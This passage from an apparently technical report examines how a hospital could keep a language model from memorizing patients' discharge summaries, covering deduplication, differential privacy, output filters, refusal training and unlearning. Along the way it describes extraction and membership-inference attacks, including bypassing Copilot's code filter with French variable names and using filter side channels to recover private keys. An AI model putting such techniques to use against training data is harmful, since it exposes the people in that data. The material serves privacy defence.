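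Lee and colleagues repeated this with different numberings until each document had 9,000 numbers, which they divided into 450 groups of 20. Two documents became candidates if all 20 numbers agreed in at least one group. For documents with similarity s, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

A pair of texts with a similarity of 0.8 has a 99.5% chance of being selected as a candidate, compared with 0.04% at 0.5, so the program spends little time comparing unrelated pairs. It then compares the candidates directly and treats them as duplicates if they are more than 80% similar.

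Small edits can put a near-copy below this threshold. If a doctor copies a 1,000-word summary and changes 25 scattered words, each change affects five sequences. The similarity drops to about 0.78, so both versions stay in the data.

### What deduplication achieved on web text

Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights on C4, a collection of 360 million web documents, and on two deduplicated versions of it. They then generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt. The table shows the share of generated tokens that belonged to a passage of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data:

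| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Similar documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Copying fell about tenfold, and the models predicted new text no worse than before.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated a million texts each from the original model and the one trained without repeated passages. The number of different 400-character training passages in the output fell from 1,427,212 to 68,090, a factor of about 20. They also found that, on average, models generated a passage that appeared 10 times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once.

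Deduplication may help less with hospital records, because C4 was extremely repetitive. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared in it 61,036 times. Carlini and others tested the same models in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) and found that, even on C4, deduplication helped only with passages that had originally appeared up to about 100 times. They suggest this is because the software missed some near-copies.

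If deduplication misses some copies of a secret, the model can still reveal it. In a recent fine-tuning experiment on Gemma 2 by Noor and colleagues, cutting the copies of each secret from 10 to 5 lowered the extraction rate from 90% to 36%.

When a deduplicated model does leak training passages, they can still be told apart from text it invented. Kandpal and colleagues' best membership test did this almost as well after deduplication (a score of 0.87) as before it (0.88).

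### Near-copies that escape the software

Exact-match deduplication with a 50-token threshold can miss copies that differ by only a few tokens. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) took invented 100-token passages and made ten versions of each, replacing four evenly spaced tokens in all but the original. The longest run shared by any two versions averaged 41 tokens, so exact matching would have kept them all. A model fine-tuned on the ten versions memorized the original almost as well as one fine-tuned on ten exact copies. The membership inference score was 0.86, against 0.90 for ten exact copies and 0.59 for a single copy.

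In *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), the same researchers measured how much each kind of near-copy contributes. They continued the training of four models with 1 to 3 billion weights, including Llama 3.2 1B, and compared the effect of altered copies with that of exact ones. A value of 1 means that an altered copy strengthened memory of the original as much as an exact copy would:

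| Change to the copy | Equivalent in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10% of tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50% of tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Paraphrased by a language model | 0.13–0.34 |

The first and last rows come from one model, GPT-Neo 1.3B. Altered copies also increased extraction by a similar proportion.

Suppose a patient's first summary contains a 100-token medical history, and the next eleven repeat it with a tenth of the tokens changed each time. By these figures, the later versions would add about as much to memorization as six or seven exact copies. If the changes were evenly spread, a search for exact 50-token matches would find none of the later versions.

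Near-copies are also common in data that developers have already deduplicated. SlimPajama is a public training dataset whose makers removed almost half of the original text as duplicate documents. Shilov and colleagues took 100 passages that still appeared in it about 1,000 times each and searched for altered versions. They estimate that removing every repeated run of 50 tokens would still leave an average of 2,500 versions of each passage that differed from the original by at most 20 edits. They chose passages with many exact copies, so a typical passage would have far fewer near-copies.

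### The same fact in different words

A model trained on reworded records can still reveal the facts in them, as one did when Wei and colleagues trained it on reworded biographies. The low values for paraphrases don't rule this out, because Shilov and colleagues were measuring memory of a particular passage. They found that paraphrases strengthened this memory more when they shared more words with the original, and concluded that shared meaning probably plays a limited role.

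These results are compatible. A model trained on twelve differently worded accounts of a patient's HIV diagnosis may be unable to recite any of them but still able to connect the patient with the diagnosis. Neither suffix arrays nor MinHash would detect the repetition, because both look for shared wording.

### Templates and short details

Hospital records contain so much standard wording that a document-level search can mistake different patients' records for duplicates. Lee and colleagues found that many near-duplicates in C4 were computer-generated pages, identical except for details such as names, places and dates. Reports of two normal colonoscopies may look much the same, and deleting one would remove a patient's record because of wording that isn't specific to that patient.

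A passage-level search has the opposite weakness. It removes the shared template and leaves the unique text around it, including the sensitive details. It also misses repeated text shorter than the threshold. A phone number is only a few tokens long, so it can remain in all twelve of a patient's summaries if the text around it differs. Even a long header with the patient's name, address and phone number may remain if each copy has a different admission date in the middle.

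Lowering the threshold isn't a good solution, because ordinary language contains many short repeats. Matches of fewer than 10 tokens were common in the collections that Lee and colleagues examined, and deleting them would leave gaps throughout the text.

The same limit matters for private messages. In a set of news sentences, 90% were shorter than 50 tokens, so the suffix array could not have matched them even if they were identical. Anyone removing duplicates from short messages should compare whole messages as well as passages.

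### When one copy is enough

Deduplication removes extra copies from the training files, but a model may still read the remaining copy several times. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of training passes roughly tripled how often a small model reproduced its training text, whether the text had many copies or few. At that rate, three passes would increase reproduction almost sixfold over one. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, both models trained on deduplicated data also copied more after the second pass than after the first.

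Models can retain unusual text even if it appears only once in their training data. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) tracked such passages through the training of Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, two open research models trained on deduplicated data. They chose passages that a compression program could not shrink much, since sensitive text is more likely to be complex than repetitive. The models memorized only a small minority of these passages but tended to retain the ones they did. Some seemed to be forgotten, then resurfaced later in training without the model being trained on them again.

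Near-copies may account for part of this result. Two of the published examples are an automatic chat-room message and a website disclaimer, kinds of text that circulate in many slightly different versions. Duan and colleagues repeated the analysis without passages that shared a run of 30 tokens with other training text, but altered copies could have passed that check too. For this reason, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues argue that researchers should count a passage as part of the training data if the data contains a near-copy of it.

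Duan and colleagues also recovered apparently forgotten passages by making small random changes to the model's weights. If the hospital publishes the model's weights, anyone can try this, so a record that doesn't surface in the hospital's tests may still surface later.

### Twelve summaries of one patient

Both algorithms compare pieces of text, but the hospital needs to limit how often each person appears. The difference is especially large in clinical records because doctors routinely copy earlier notes. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia analysed 104 million notes in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (2022) and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier documentation, about half of it from the same author's notes and half from someone else's.

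When a patient has been admitted twelve times, each summary describes a different stay, but all twelve mention the same diabetes, heart operation and daughter who helps at home. Two 1,000-word summaries that share an identical 300-word history have a MinHash similarity of only about 0.17, so a document-level search keeps all twelve. A passage-level search would remove the identical history from eleven of them. But once a doctor has updated the patient's age, a drug dose and the date of the last scan, that search may find no identical passage long enough to remove.

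Even reordering a phrase can break a match. *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora* gives an example in which "acute" moves from describing the gallbladder inflammation to describing the abdominal pain. The two sentences contain the same words, but their sequences match by only 73%.

The hospital can address this by grouping summaries by patient number before it removes the numbers. It could then keep the full medical history only in each patient's latest summary, or limit how many summaries each patient contributes. With one summary per patient, the collection would shrink from 100,000 summaries to 60,000. A phone number that de-identification had missed in all twelve of a patient's summaries would then appear once per training pass instead of twelve times. However, the model would learn less about the sickest patients and about how illnesses develop over several admissions.

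Grouping by patient number still misses some information about a person. A mother's psychiatric history may appear in her three children's summaries, and a patient who registered twice may have two numbers. Staff can look for duplicate registrations by matching names and birth dates, but finding details about relatives requires searching the text itself.

The hospital should search for duplicates in the original text, on its own secure computers, before it replaces names with varying substitutes. Replacing the names first turns exact copies into near-copies that the software may miss.

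### What the hospital can expect from it

Deduplication is worth doing for almost any collection because it takes little compute, rarely harms the model and reduces how much training text the model reproduces on average. It works best against long passages with many exact copies. It also supports other protections, because even a model trained with differential privacy can be strongly influenced by many copies of the same record, as Kandpal and colleagues point out.

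Removing duplicates gives no assurance about any particular record, and Lee and colleagues warn that it isn't sufficient for medical records, which they think should never be used as training data. Even after the hospital has removed repeated text and limited how many summaries each person contributes, it cannot tell a patient with a rare disease and a single admission that the model has not memorized their summary, because that summary had no duplicates to remove.

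## Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy protects even patients whose summaries have no duplicates to remove. It changes the training procedure so that no single record can influence the finished model much, and it quantifies the influence that remains.

### What the guarantee means

The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one unit of data, such as one discharge summary. A training procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

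Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. S can be any set of models that matters to an attacker, such as all those that reveal a particular phone number. Including a record can raise the probability that training produces a model in S to at most e^ε times what it would be without the record, plus δ. This holds whatever else the attacker knows.

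If epsilon is 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4. Suppose a summary contains a four-digit door code. Someone who guesses the code once, using a model that wasn't trained on the summary, has a 0.01% chance of being right. If the model was trained on the summary, the chance is at most about 0.07%. With a hundred guesses, training on the summary could raise the chance from 1% to about 7.4%.

The same factor limits membership inference. An attacker who thinks it equally likely that a record was or wasn't in the training data starts with odds of 1 to 1. The model can raise these to at most 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. The table gives the corresponding limits for other values of epsilon, leaving out delta:

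| Epsilon | Largest factor | Guessing a four-digit secret once | Certainty about membership, from an even bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.07% | 88% |
| 5 | 148 | 1.5% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 30% | 99.97% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | no useful limit | over 99.9999% |

Delta allows for rare outcomes in which the factor doesn't hold. A procedure that published each patient's record in full with probability delta, and did nothing else, would satisfy the definition with an epsilon of zero. With 60,000 patients and a delta of 0.00001, it would have a 45% chance of publishing at least one record. Real training methods don't fail this way, but the example shows why delta should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data.

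*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes any use of the weights after training as post-processing, which cannot weaken the privacy guarantee unless someone goes back to the original records. If the hospital publishes the weights, the limit therefore still applies to someone who submits unlimited prompts, alters the weights or invents a new attack ten years later. No other protection for a published model holds in all these cases. The same paper points out that some releases need less protection, because a model behind an interface exposes only its outputs.

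### How the training works

The standard method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, which Abadi and others introduced in 2016. It repeats these steps many thousands of times:

1. Choose a batch of records at random.
2. For each record separately, compute the gradient, a list of changes to the weights that would reduce the loss on that record fastest.
3. Clip each gradient, which means shortening it to a fixed maximum length C if it is longer.
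4. Add the clipped gradients together, add random noise to every number in the total, and divide by the batch size.
5. Adjust the weights using the result.

For a batch of B records with gradients g₁ to g_B, the adjustment is based on

(1/B) × (Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise), where clip(g) = g / max(1, ‖g‖/C)

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier the developer chooses.

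A summary with an unusual diagnosis is harder for the model to predict, so its gradient may be ten times as long as a routine summary's. In ordinary training, it would then change the weights ten times as much. Clipping caps both gradients at the same length, and the added noise makes it hard to tell whether any one summary was in the batch. The model can still learn a pattern that appears in thousands of summaries, because their gradients point in a similar direction and add up, but a phone number in a single summary is mostly lost in the noise.

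Each step still reveals a little about the records in its batch. A program called a privacy accountant calculates the total epsilon and delta from the noise multiplier, the batch size, the number of records and the number of steps. Developers usually choose epsilon and delta first, then use the program to calculate how much noise to add.

The calculation is valid only if the training code does exactly what the accounting assumes, and mismatches are easy to introduce. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), a blog post on Google's differentially private model, describes one. The best accounting assumes that every record has the same independent chance of entering each batch, so batch sizes vary, but ordinary training software loads batches of a fixed size. Sinha and McKenna corrected the mismatch by padding small batches and trimming large ones. The hospital would need to check its own code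 before relying on the published numbers.

### VaultGemma

When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy, at 1 billion weights. According to the technical report *VaultGemma* (2025), Google trained it on the same 13-trillion-token collection as Gemma 2, with an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. This guarantee applied to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens.

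The developers tested for memorization by running the standard prefix and suffix test on about a million passages from the training data. They found no exact matches and no near matches, defined as differing by up to 10%. Every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had shown detectable memorization.

The protection greatly reduced the model's abilities. The table gives its percentage scores on four standard tests, beside those of a newer Google model of similar size and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019:

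| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Everyday social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| General-knowledge trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap with Gemma 3 comes from training improvements unrelated to privacy, since VaultGemma follows the older Gemma 2 recipe. But the biggest loss is in trivia, which requires recalling specific facts, as one would expect from a method that limits learning from individual passages.

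VaultGemma's guarantee covers only its pretraining text. If the hospital fine-tuned the model on discharge summaries without differential privacy, the summaries would have no formal protection. Noor and colleagues extracted planted secrets from VaultGemma after this kind of fine-tuning.

### Copies and the privacy unit

An epsilon means little without the privacy unit. VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Its developers split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a unit may hold part of a report or several whole emails. They also drew more heavily on their better sources, so a document could enter the training data up to seven times, although most sources contributed each document fewer than three times. Under their guarantee, each copy counts as a separate unit.

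A standard result called group privacy gives the protection for information that appears in k units. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, states it as follows: if a procedure is (ε, δ)-private for one unit, then for k units it is

(kε, k × e^(kε) × δ)-private

For a secret in a document that VaultGemma was trained on seven times, epsilon is therefore 14, which allows a disclosure to become about 1.2 million times as likely. A one-in-a-million guess could become a near certainty without breaking the guarantee. Delta also grows, from about one in ten billion to about one in a thousand.

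The general rule overstates the risk for DP-SGD, and Ganesh gives an exact calculation. But if delta stays the same, the true epsilon for k copies is still at least k times the epsilon for one. When the data contains many copies, the guarantee therefore stays weak however precisely epsilon is calculated, but removing duplicates before training can strengthen it.

### Why observed leakage is lower than the bound

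An epsilon of 14 gives no formal protection for a four-digit secret, yet tests found no memorization in VaultGemma, even though some of its training documents appeared several times. In other tests, models also leaked less than their formal guarantees allowed. Noor and colleagues extracted no secrets from models trained at an epsilon of 5, even with 50 copies of a secret in the data. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on computer-generated medical records at an epsilon of 8, with some of the invented medication names repeated 64 times. The group-privacy epsilon for those names is 512, but the models assigned them low probabilities.

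The bound is so much looser because it assumes an exceptionally powerful attacker. Ganesh's exact calculation, for example, assumes an attacker who sees the weights after every training step, whereas someone who downloads the finished model sees only the final weights. The bound must also hold for the most revealing record possible. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, note that an epsilon of 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, but that earlier researchers found even larger values effective against attempts to reconstruct training data.

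Adding noise can be worthwhile even when the formal guarantee is weak, but the evidence for protection then comes from testing, which covers only the attacks that somebody tried. A custodian who reads that a model "was trained with differential privacy at an epsilon of 8" should ask which unit the epsilon applies to, and whether the developer is relying on the formal bound or on tests. Names in the output don't show whether the protection failed, since Szep and colleagues found that models can guess names they never learned from the records.

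### A patient with twelve summaries

Suppose the hospital trains with an epsilon of 2 and treats each summary as one unit. The factor is 7.4 for a patient with one admission, but for a patient with twelve, epsilon rises to 24 and the factor to about 26 billion. The patients with the most admissions would get practically no formal protection, even though the published epsilon is still 2.

The remedy is to make the person the privacy unit, so that D and D′ differ by all the data one patient contributed. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of doing this.

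One way to protect a whole patient instead of a single record is to limit each person to k records and add enough noise to protect k records at once. If the hospital kept all twelve of a patient's summaries and wanted an epsilon of 2 for the patient, the simple rule of dividing epsilon by the number of records would require about 0.17 for each summary. Another way is to sample people instead of records. At each step, the program picks a batch of patients, averages the gradients of several summaries from each, and clips that average, so a patient with twelve admissions can't influence the weights more than a patient with one.

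Chua and colleagues tested both on the Enron emails with a small GPT-2 model, treating each sender as one person. Half of the senders had written no more than two emails, while one had written 5,049. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better. With up to ten emails per sender and noise to match, the results were:

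| Epsilon per person | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 19.5 |
| 8 | 28.5 |
| 3 | 31.5 |
| 1 | 35.2 |

Sampling by person gave broadly similar figures. The best limit on emails per sender depended on epsilon, because extra emails give the model more to learn from but also require more noise. Five emails per sender worked better than ten at an epsilon of 1, while ten worked better at an epsilon of 8. Choosing each sender's longest emails also helped slightly.

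The hospital may find person-level training harder than these results suggest. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) notes that research on it commonly uses data from around 100,000 people, but the hospital has 60,000 patients. Standard training software also can't efficiently load data person by person.

If the hospital manages it with an epsilon of 2 and a very small delta, it can promise every patient that no matter how someone uses the model, their chance of uncovering a particular secret in that patient's summaries is at most about seven times what it would have been if those summaries had been left out.

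*Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* (2022) reports that Google had launched the first language model trained on user data with a formal differential privacy guarantee for each person. Google stated the guarantee in a different unit, which converts to an epsilon of roughly 9 with a delta of one in ten billion. That bound alone provides only weak protection for a short secret.

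### The cost in data and computing power

Differential privacy works best with very large batches, because the same noise is then spread over more records. VaultGemma was trained for 100,000 steps on batches of about 518,000 sequences, using 2,048 of Google's specialised processors. In total, it processed about 53 trillion tokens, or more than 50,000 for each of its weights, compared with the usual advice of about 20 for ordinary training.

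McKenna and colleagues worked out the best way to divide a computing budget between model size, batch size and number of training steps. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights at many levels of noise, and used the results to predict the loss for other combinations. The best model was usually at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without it. For a training run of 10²² calculations, for example, the best size was about 100 million weights instead of about 10 billion.

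Extra computing power also stops helping much at some point. With data from 100 million people and an epsilon of 1, McKenna and colleagues found little benefit beyond about 10²⁰ calculations. Weakening the guarantee by raising epsilon also has diminishing returns unless the batch size or the amount of data grows with it. A hospital disappointed with its model at an epsilon of 4 may therefore gain little by accepting 8 and changing nothing else.

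One estimate is that the best possible training of a billion-weight model would require data from a billion people, an epsilon of about 10 and 10²³ calculations. Google could train VaultGemma because it used sequences instead of people as the unit of privacy, and 13 trillion tokens make nearly 13 billion sequences. A hospital with 60,000 patients cannot train a useful language model from scratch this way, so it has to start from a pretrained model.

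### Starting from a public model

The usual approach is to take a model pretrained on web text without differential privacy and use DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on the sensitive records. The model has already learned grammar and general medicine, so it has less to learn during the noisy training. In *Position* (2022), Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini illustrate the benefit with image recognition. A model trained from scratch on a standard collection of photographs reached 39.2% accuracy at an epsilon of 8. A model pretrained on 4 billion web images reached 86.8% even at an epsilon of 1, a far stricter guarantee.

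Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless object to calling such models private. Web text contains sensitive material that people posted for a limited purpose, or that somebody else posted about them. The finished model can still reproduce this text, and if someone finds their details in the output, the developers can only explain that those details were not in the part of the training data "considered worth protecting". Tramèr and colleagues fear that such cases will undermine public trust in differential privacy. The developers of VaultGemma agree that labelling these models private can create a false sense of security.

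This objection mainly affects how the hospital can describe its model. The hospital can truthfully say that it trained on its patients' summaries with differential privacy, but not that the model is private. Before the hospital trained it, the base model may have memorized a local newspaper's online report of a patient's accident, or any hospital records that had leaked onto the web and into the pretraining data.

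Tests of differentially private fine-tuning may overstate its usefulness for sensitive data. Researchers often use "private" data that closely resembles the public pretraining data, so the model has little left to learn from it. Medical records are poorly represented on the web, so these results may not carry over to them. The choice of public text can also affect performance. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) uses the private data, under differential privacy, to decide how to mix public sources for pretraining. On one task at an epsilon of 1, this reduced perplexity by about 13% compared with an equal mix.

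Tramèr and colleagues also warn that the best pretrained models are too large to run on people's own devices, so users have to send private data to a third party. The hospital would face a similar trade-off if it sent its summaries to a cloud company for fine-tuning. Differential privacy would protect the summaries from the model's future users, but not from the company.

### What it costs on discharge summaries

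In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) measured the loss on 44,778 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, an American collection of intensive-care records. They trained models to assign each summary diagnosis codes from the 50 most common. All the final models were versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights. Delta was 0.00001, and the privacy unit was one summary.

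They compared direct DP-SGD with two indirect methods. In one, a larger model learned from the real summaries with differential privacy and then wrote artificial ones, on which they trained the final model. In the other, called distillation, they trained two larger models with differential privacy, one to write summaries and one to code them, and the final model learned to copy the second model's judgements on the first model's text. The scores combine precision and recall, with 1 being perfect:

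| Method | Epsilon 2 | Epsilon 4 | Epsilon 6 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct DP-SGD | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 5–10 hours |
| Artificial summaries | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 14–15 hours |
| Distillation | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 38–49 hours |

Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.52 after three hours. The best private model scored more than a third lower and took over ten times as long to train. Protecting each patient's data as a whole would probably have lowered the score further.

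The hospital has about twice as many summaries, which should help, and it wants a model that writes text instead of assigning codes. But the experiment is the closest available guide, and its results suggest that the hospital should run a small trial before committing to differential privacy.

Dufour and Duncan also ran a membership inference attack. It scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on the protected models, which is no better than guessing, and epsilon made no clear difference. This is limited evidence that differential privacy stops the attack, because the attack barely worked on the unprotected model, where it scored only 0.57.

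### Artificial records

The hospital can read and share artificial text written by a differentially private model, and train any number of models on it, without weakening the privacy guarantee. But Dufour and Duncan's artificial summaries gave poor results even for the most common diagnoses and did not improve as epsilon increased, which they attribute to the quality of the text.

Newer methods may do better. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) reports that training on its differentially private synthetic text scored close to the 34.6% achieved by fine-tuning on the real private text. Given the results on hospital coding, this may not hold for discharge summaries.

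The protection comes from how the generator was trained, not from the text being artificial. A language model that only rewrites each record can carry a patient's private details into the new version. Zhao and colleagues compared DP-SGD with such rewriting on computer-generated records. DP-SGD reduced leakage but made the model noticeably worse at predicting new records. Rewriting with an instruction to replace rare details gave a better balance between leakage and prediction in their tests, but it has no mathematical guarantee.

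That experiment favoured rewriting in two ways. It used only 5,000 patient records, and differential privacy needs large datasets. It also scored models on how well they predicted typical records, not on whether they were medically correct. In one published example, the rewriting model replaced an invented medication with imatinib, a cancer drug, in the record of a patient with high blood pressure and tooth decay. A clinical model trained on many such records could learn dangerous associations.

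### More invented facts

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found a cost that the usual measures miss. They fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that were newer than its pretraining data and asked it to write articles on some of the same topics. A program then checked what percentage of the claims the real article supported:

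| Model | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without differential privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned with an epsilon of 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned with an epsilon of 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Differential privacy removed most of the factual benefit of fine-tuning, and all of it for AI topics at an epsilon of 8. The differences are a few points, and the scoring program often disagreed with human judges, but the judges also found more unsupported claims in articles by the model trained with differential privacy. VaultGemma likewise produced fewer correct claims than the ordinary Gemma models.

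The protected models often had better perplexity than the unprotected one on the same topics, so a developer who checked only perplexity would have missed the problem. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise spreads probability over more tokens, including wrong ones. Where the model failed to learn a fact, it then writes something false instead of leaving the fact out.

In another experiment, they trained a small GPT-2 model on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 training passes. At an epsilon of 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at 13 or below it learned none. Differential privacy performs worst on tiny datasets like this one, so the thresholds won't carry over to 100,000 summaries. Still, the hospital should expect its model to learn little about diseases that only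 a few patients have, and should have doctors check what the model writes about them.

Fine-tuning with differential privacy did not noticeably damage what GPT-J already knew. The risk is greatest for whatever the hospital hopes to add.

### Facts that come from other people's records

Differential privacy limits what a model learns from one person's data, but the model can still reveal things about that person through what it learns from everyone else's. If thousands of summaries show that doctors prescribe a certain combination of drugs only for HIV, the model will learn this. Someone who knows which drugs a neighbour takes can then ask what they are for, and would get the same answer even if none of the summaries were about the neighbour.

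Details about a patient can also appear in other patients' summaries. Suppose a mother's psychiatric history is in her own record and in those of her three children. If the hospital protects each patient with an epsilon of 2, the epsilon for her history is 8 because it appears in four patients' data, and including it can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 3,000. Emails raise the same problem. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* left out received and forwarded messages because text with several authors needs a more complicated guarantee.

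Sinha and McKenna write that if many training sequences contain information about a fact, VaultGemma will generally be able to provide it. At the hospital, this limit applies most strongly to the staff. A senior doctor's name may appear in the summaries of thousands of patients, and no patient-level epsilon will keep the model from learning it. The hospital has to remove those names from the text before training.

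## Output filters, refusals and unlearning

De-identification, deduplication and differential privacy have to be applied before training ends. If the hospital finds afterwards that its model has memorized patients' details, it can block them in the output, train the model to refuse requests for them, or adjust the weights so that the model is less likely to produce them. It can also discard the model and train a new one without the data.

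### How an output filter works

An output filter is a separate program that checks a model's text before the user sees it. Some filters look for patterns, such as ten digits in the format of a phone number. Others compare the output with a list of names or with the training text.

In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that checks each token before the model adds it to the output. If the token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data, the model has to choose a different one.

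Searching the full training text at every step would be too slow, so the researchers used a compact index called a Bloom filter, which is a long row of zeros and ones. For each training sequence, the program uses a formula to pick several positions and sets them to one. To check a new sequence, it looks up the positions the formula gives for that sequence. If any is still zero, the sequence was not in the data. If all are one, it probably was, although other sequences may have set the same positions by coincidence. The filter therefore never misses an exact copy of an indexed sequence, but it occasionally blocks new text.

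For the 800-gigabyte Pile, the index took up 40.5 gigabytes, or 1.6 gigabytes when limited to repeated sequences. The hospital should index its whole collection, which is small enough for this, because an index of repeated sequences would leave out much of the text about patients with one admission. It should still exclude standard wording that appears in many patients' summaries, or the filter will constantly interrupt harmless text.

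### Altered copies

Ippolito and colleagues showed that blocking exact matches lets slightly altered text through. On GPT-Neo models with up to 6 billion weights, their filter made outputs much less similar to the training text on average. But sometimes the model changed only a few tokens, such as by misspelling a word or writing "&" for "and", and otherwise continued the memorized passage. Many of these close copies were lists of numbers, which is a concern for records full of laboratory results.

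They found the same weakness in Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant. Its filter blocked a well-known piece of code from a computer game, but when the prompt used French variable names, Copilot reproduced the code with French names and the filter let it through. They conclude that such filters are "necessary but not sufficient".

Copilot still relies on matching. GitHub compares each suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code with an index of all public code on its site. Depending on the user's settings, Copilot discards matching suggestions or shows them with a link to the source. GitHub also checks responses for unique identifiers and cuts short or discards any that contain them. Google Cloud, which sells access to Google's models, stops a response that may recite a source or contain sensitive personal information, and lets customers block chosen terms. Neither company's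 description gives a rate of missed disclosures.

Like deduplication software, a passage filter misses paraphrases and short details such as a diagnosis. Checking outputs against a list of patients' names and phone numbers would catch some of these cases, but not a description that identifies someone without naming them.

### What the filter itself can reveal

A filter can recognise a patient's text only if it has the text or an index of it. A Bloom filter is an index that contains no readable sentences, but anyone who obtains a copy can test guesses against it, for example by trying every possible phone number after a familiar heading, so the hospital would have to guard it as carefully as the records.

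Deleting data can also make a filter miss it. GitHub refreshes its index every few months, so code that its owner deleted before the latest refresh may be missing from the index, and a model could reproduce that code without triggering the filter. Similarly, if a patient withdraws and the hospital erases every trace of their summaries, the filter can no longer detect those summaries in the model's output.

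Users can also learn about the training data from what a filter blocks. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, showed that this allows almost perfect membership inference, which means determining whether a given passage was in the training data. If a filter blocks every passage from the training data, any passage that gets through was not in that data. If the model can't output a passage even when the prompt makes it the obvious continuation, the passage was probably in the training data. They used this to recover private access keys from a model's training data, even though the model had not memorized them.

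A filter can therefore expose patients whom the model alone would not. Differential privacy's protection also no longer holds once a filter uses the original records.

Debenedetti and colleagues found a related problem with removing duplicates before differentially private training. An attacker who can add text to the training data can infer whether a record was already there by learning which of the added passages the software removed. The researchers still recommend deduplication, because leaving duplicates in the data is more dangerous. Few outsiders could add text to a hospital's discharge summaries, but a company that trains on customers' messages should take the attack seriously.

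### Training a model to refuse

Developers teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on requests for private information paired with replies such as "I can't share that". This training makes the refusal more probable than the answer, but it doesn't necessarily remove the answer from the model.

Xiong and colleagues describe research on code-writing models in which text memorized during fine-tuning usually survived later training on human preferences. They also report that one attack made chat models output up to 150 times as much memorized text as typical user queries did. The chat training had hidden this text from most users without removing it.

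Refusals also depend on the model recognising a request for private information. If a doctor asks for a sample discharge summary after a hip fracture, the model has no reason to refuse, but it may include a real patient's history. If the hospital trains the model to refuse only for patients who have withdrawn, a refusal shows that the person was a patient. Training it to give the same reply for invented names would reduce this risk.

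### How unlearning works

Unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen chosen records. The simplest method, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to increase the loss on those records, the reverse of ordinary training. Used alone, it can ruin the model. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) reports that it reduced Llama 3's score for general usefulness from 0.62 to zero.

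Most methods therefore also train on a sample of records that the model should keep. One version, gradient difference, maximises

average loss on the records to forget − λ × average loss on the records to keep

where λ sets how strongly the method protects the retained records.

Other methods leave the weights unchanged and instead add instructions to the prompt or alter the token probabilities after the model computes them. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* that the information therefore stays in the model, where anyone who has the weights can recover it.

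### What the 84.3% figure counts

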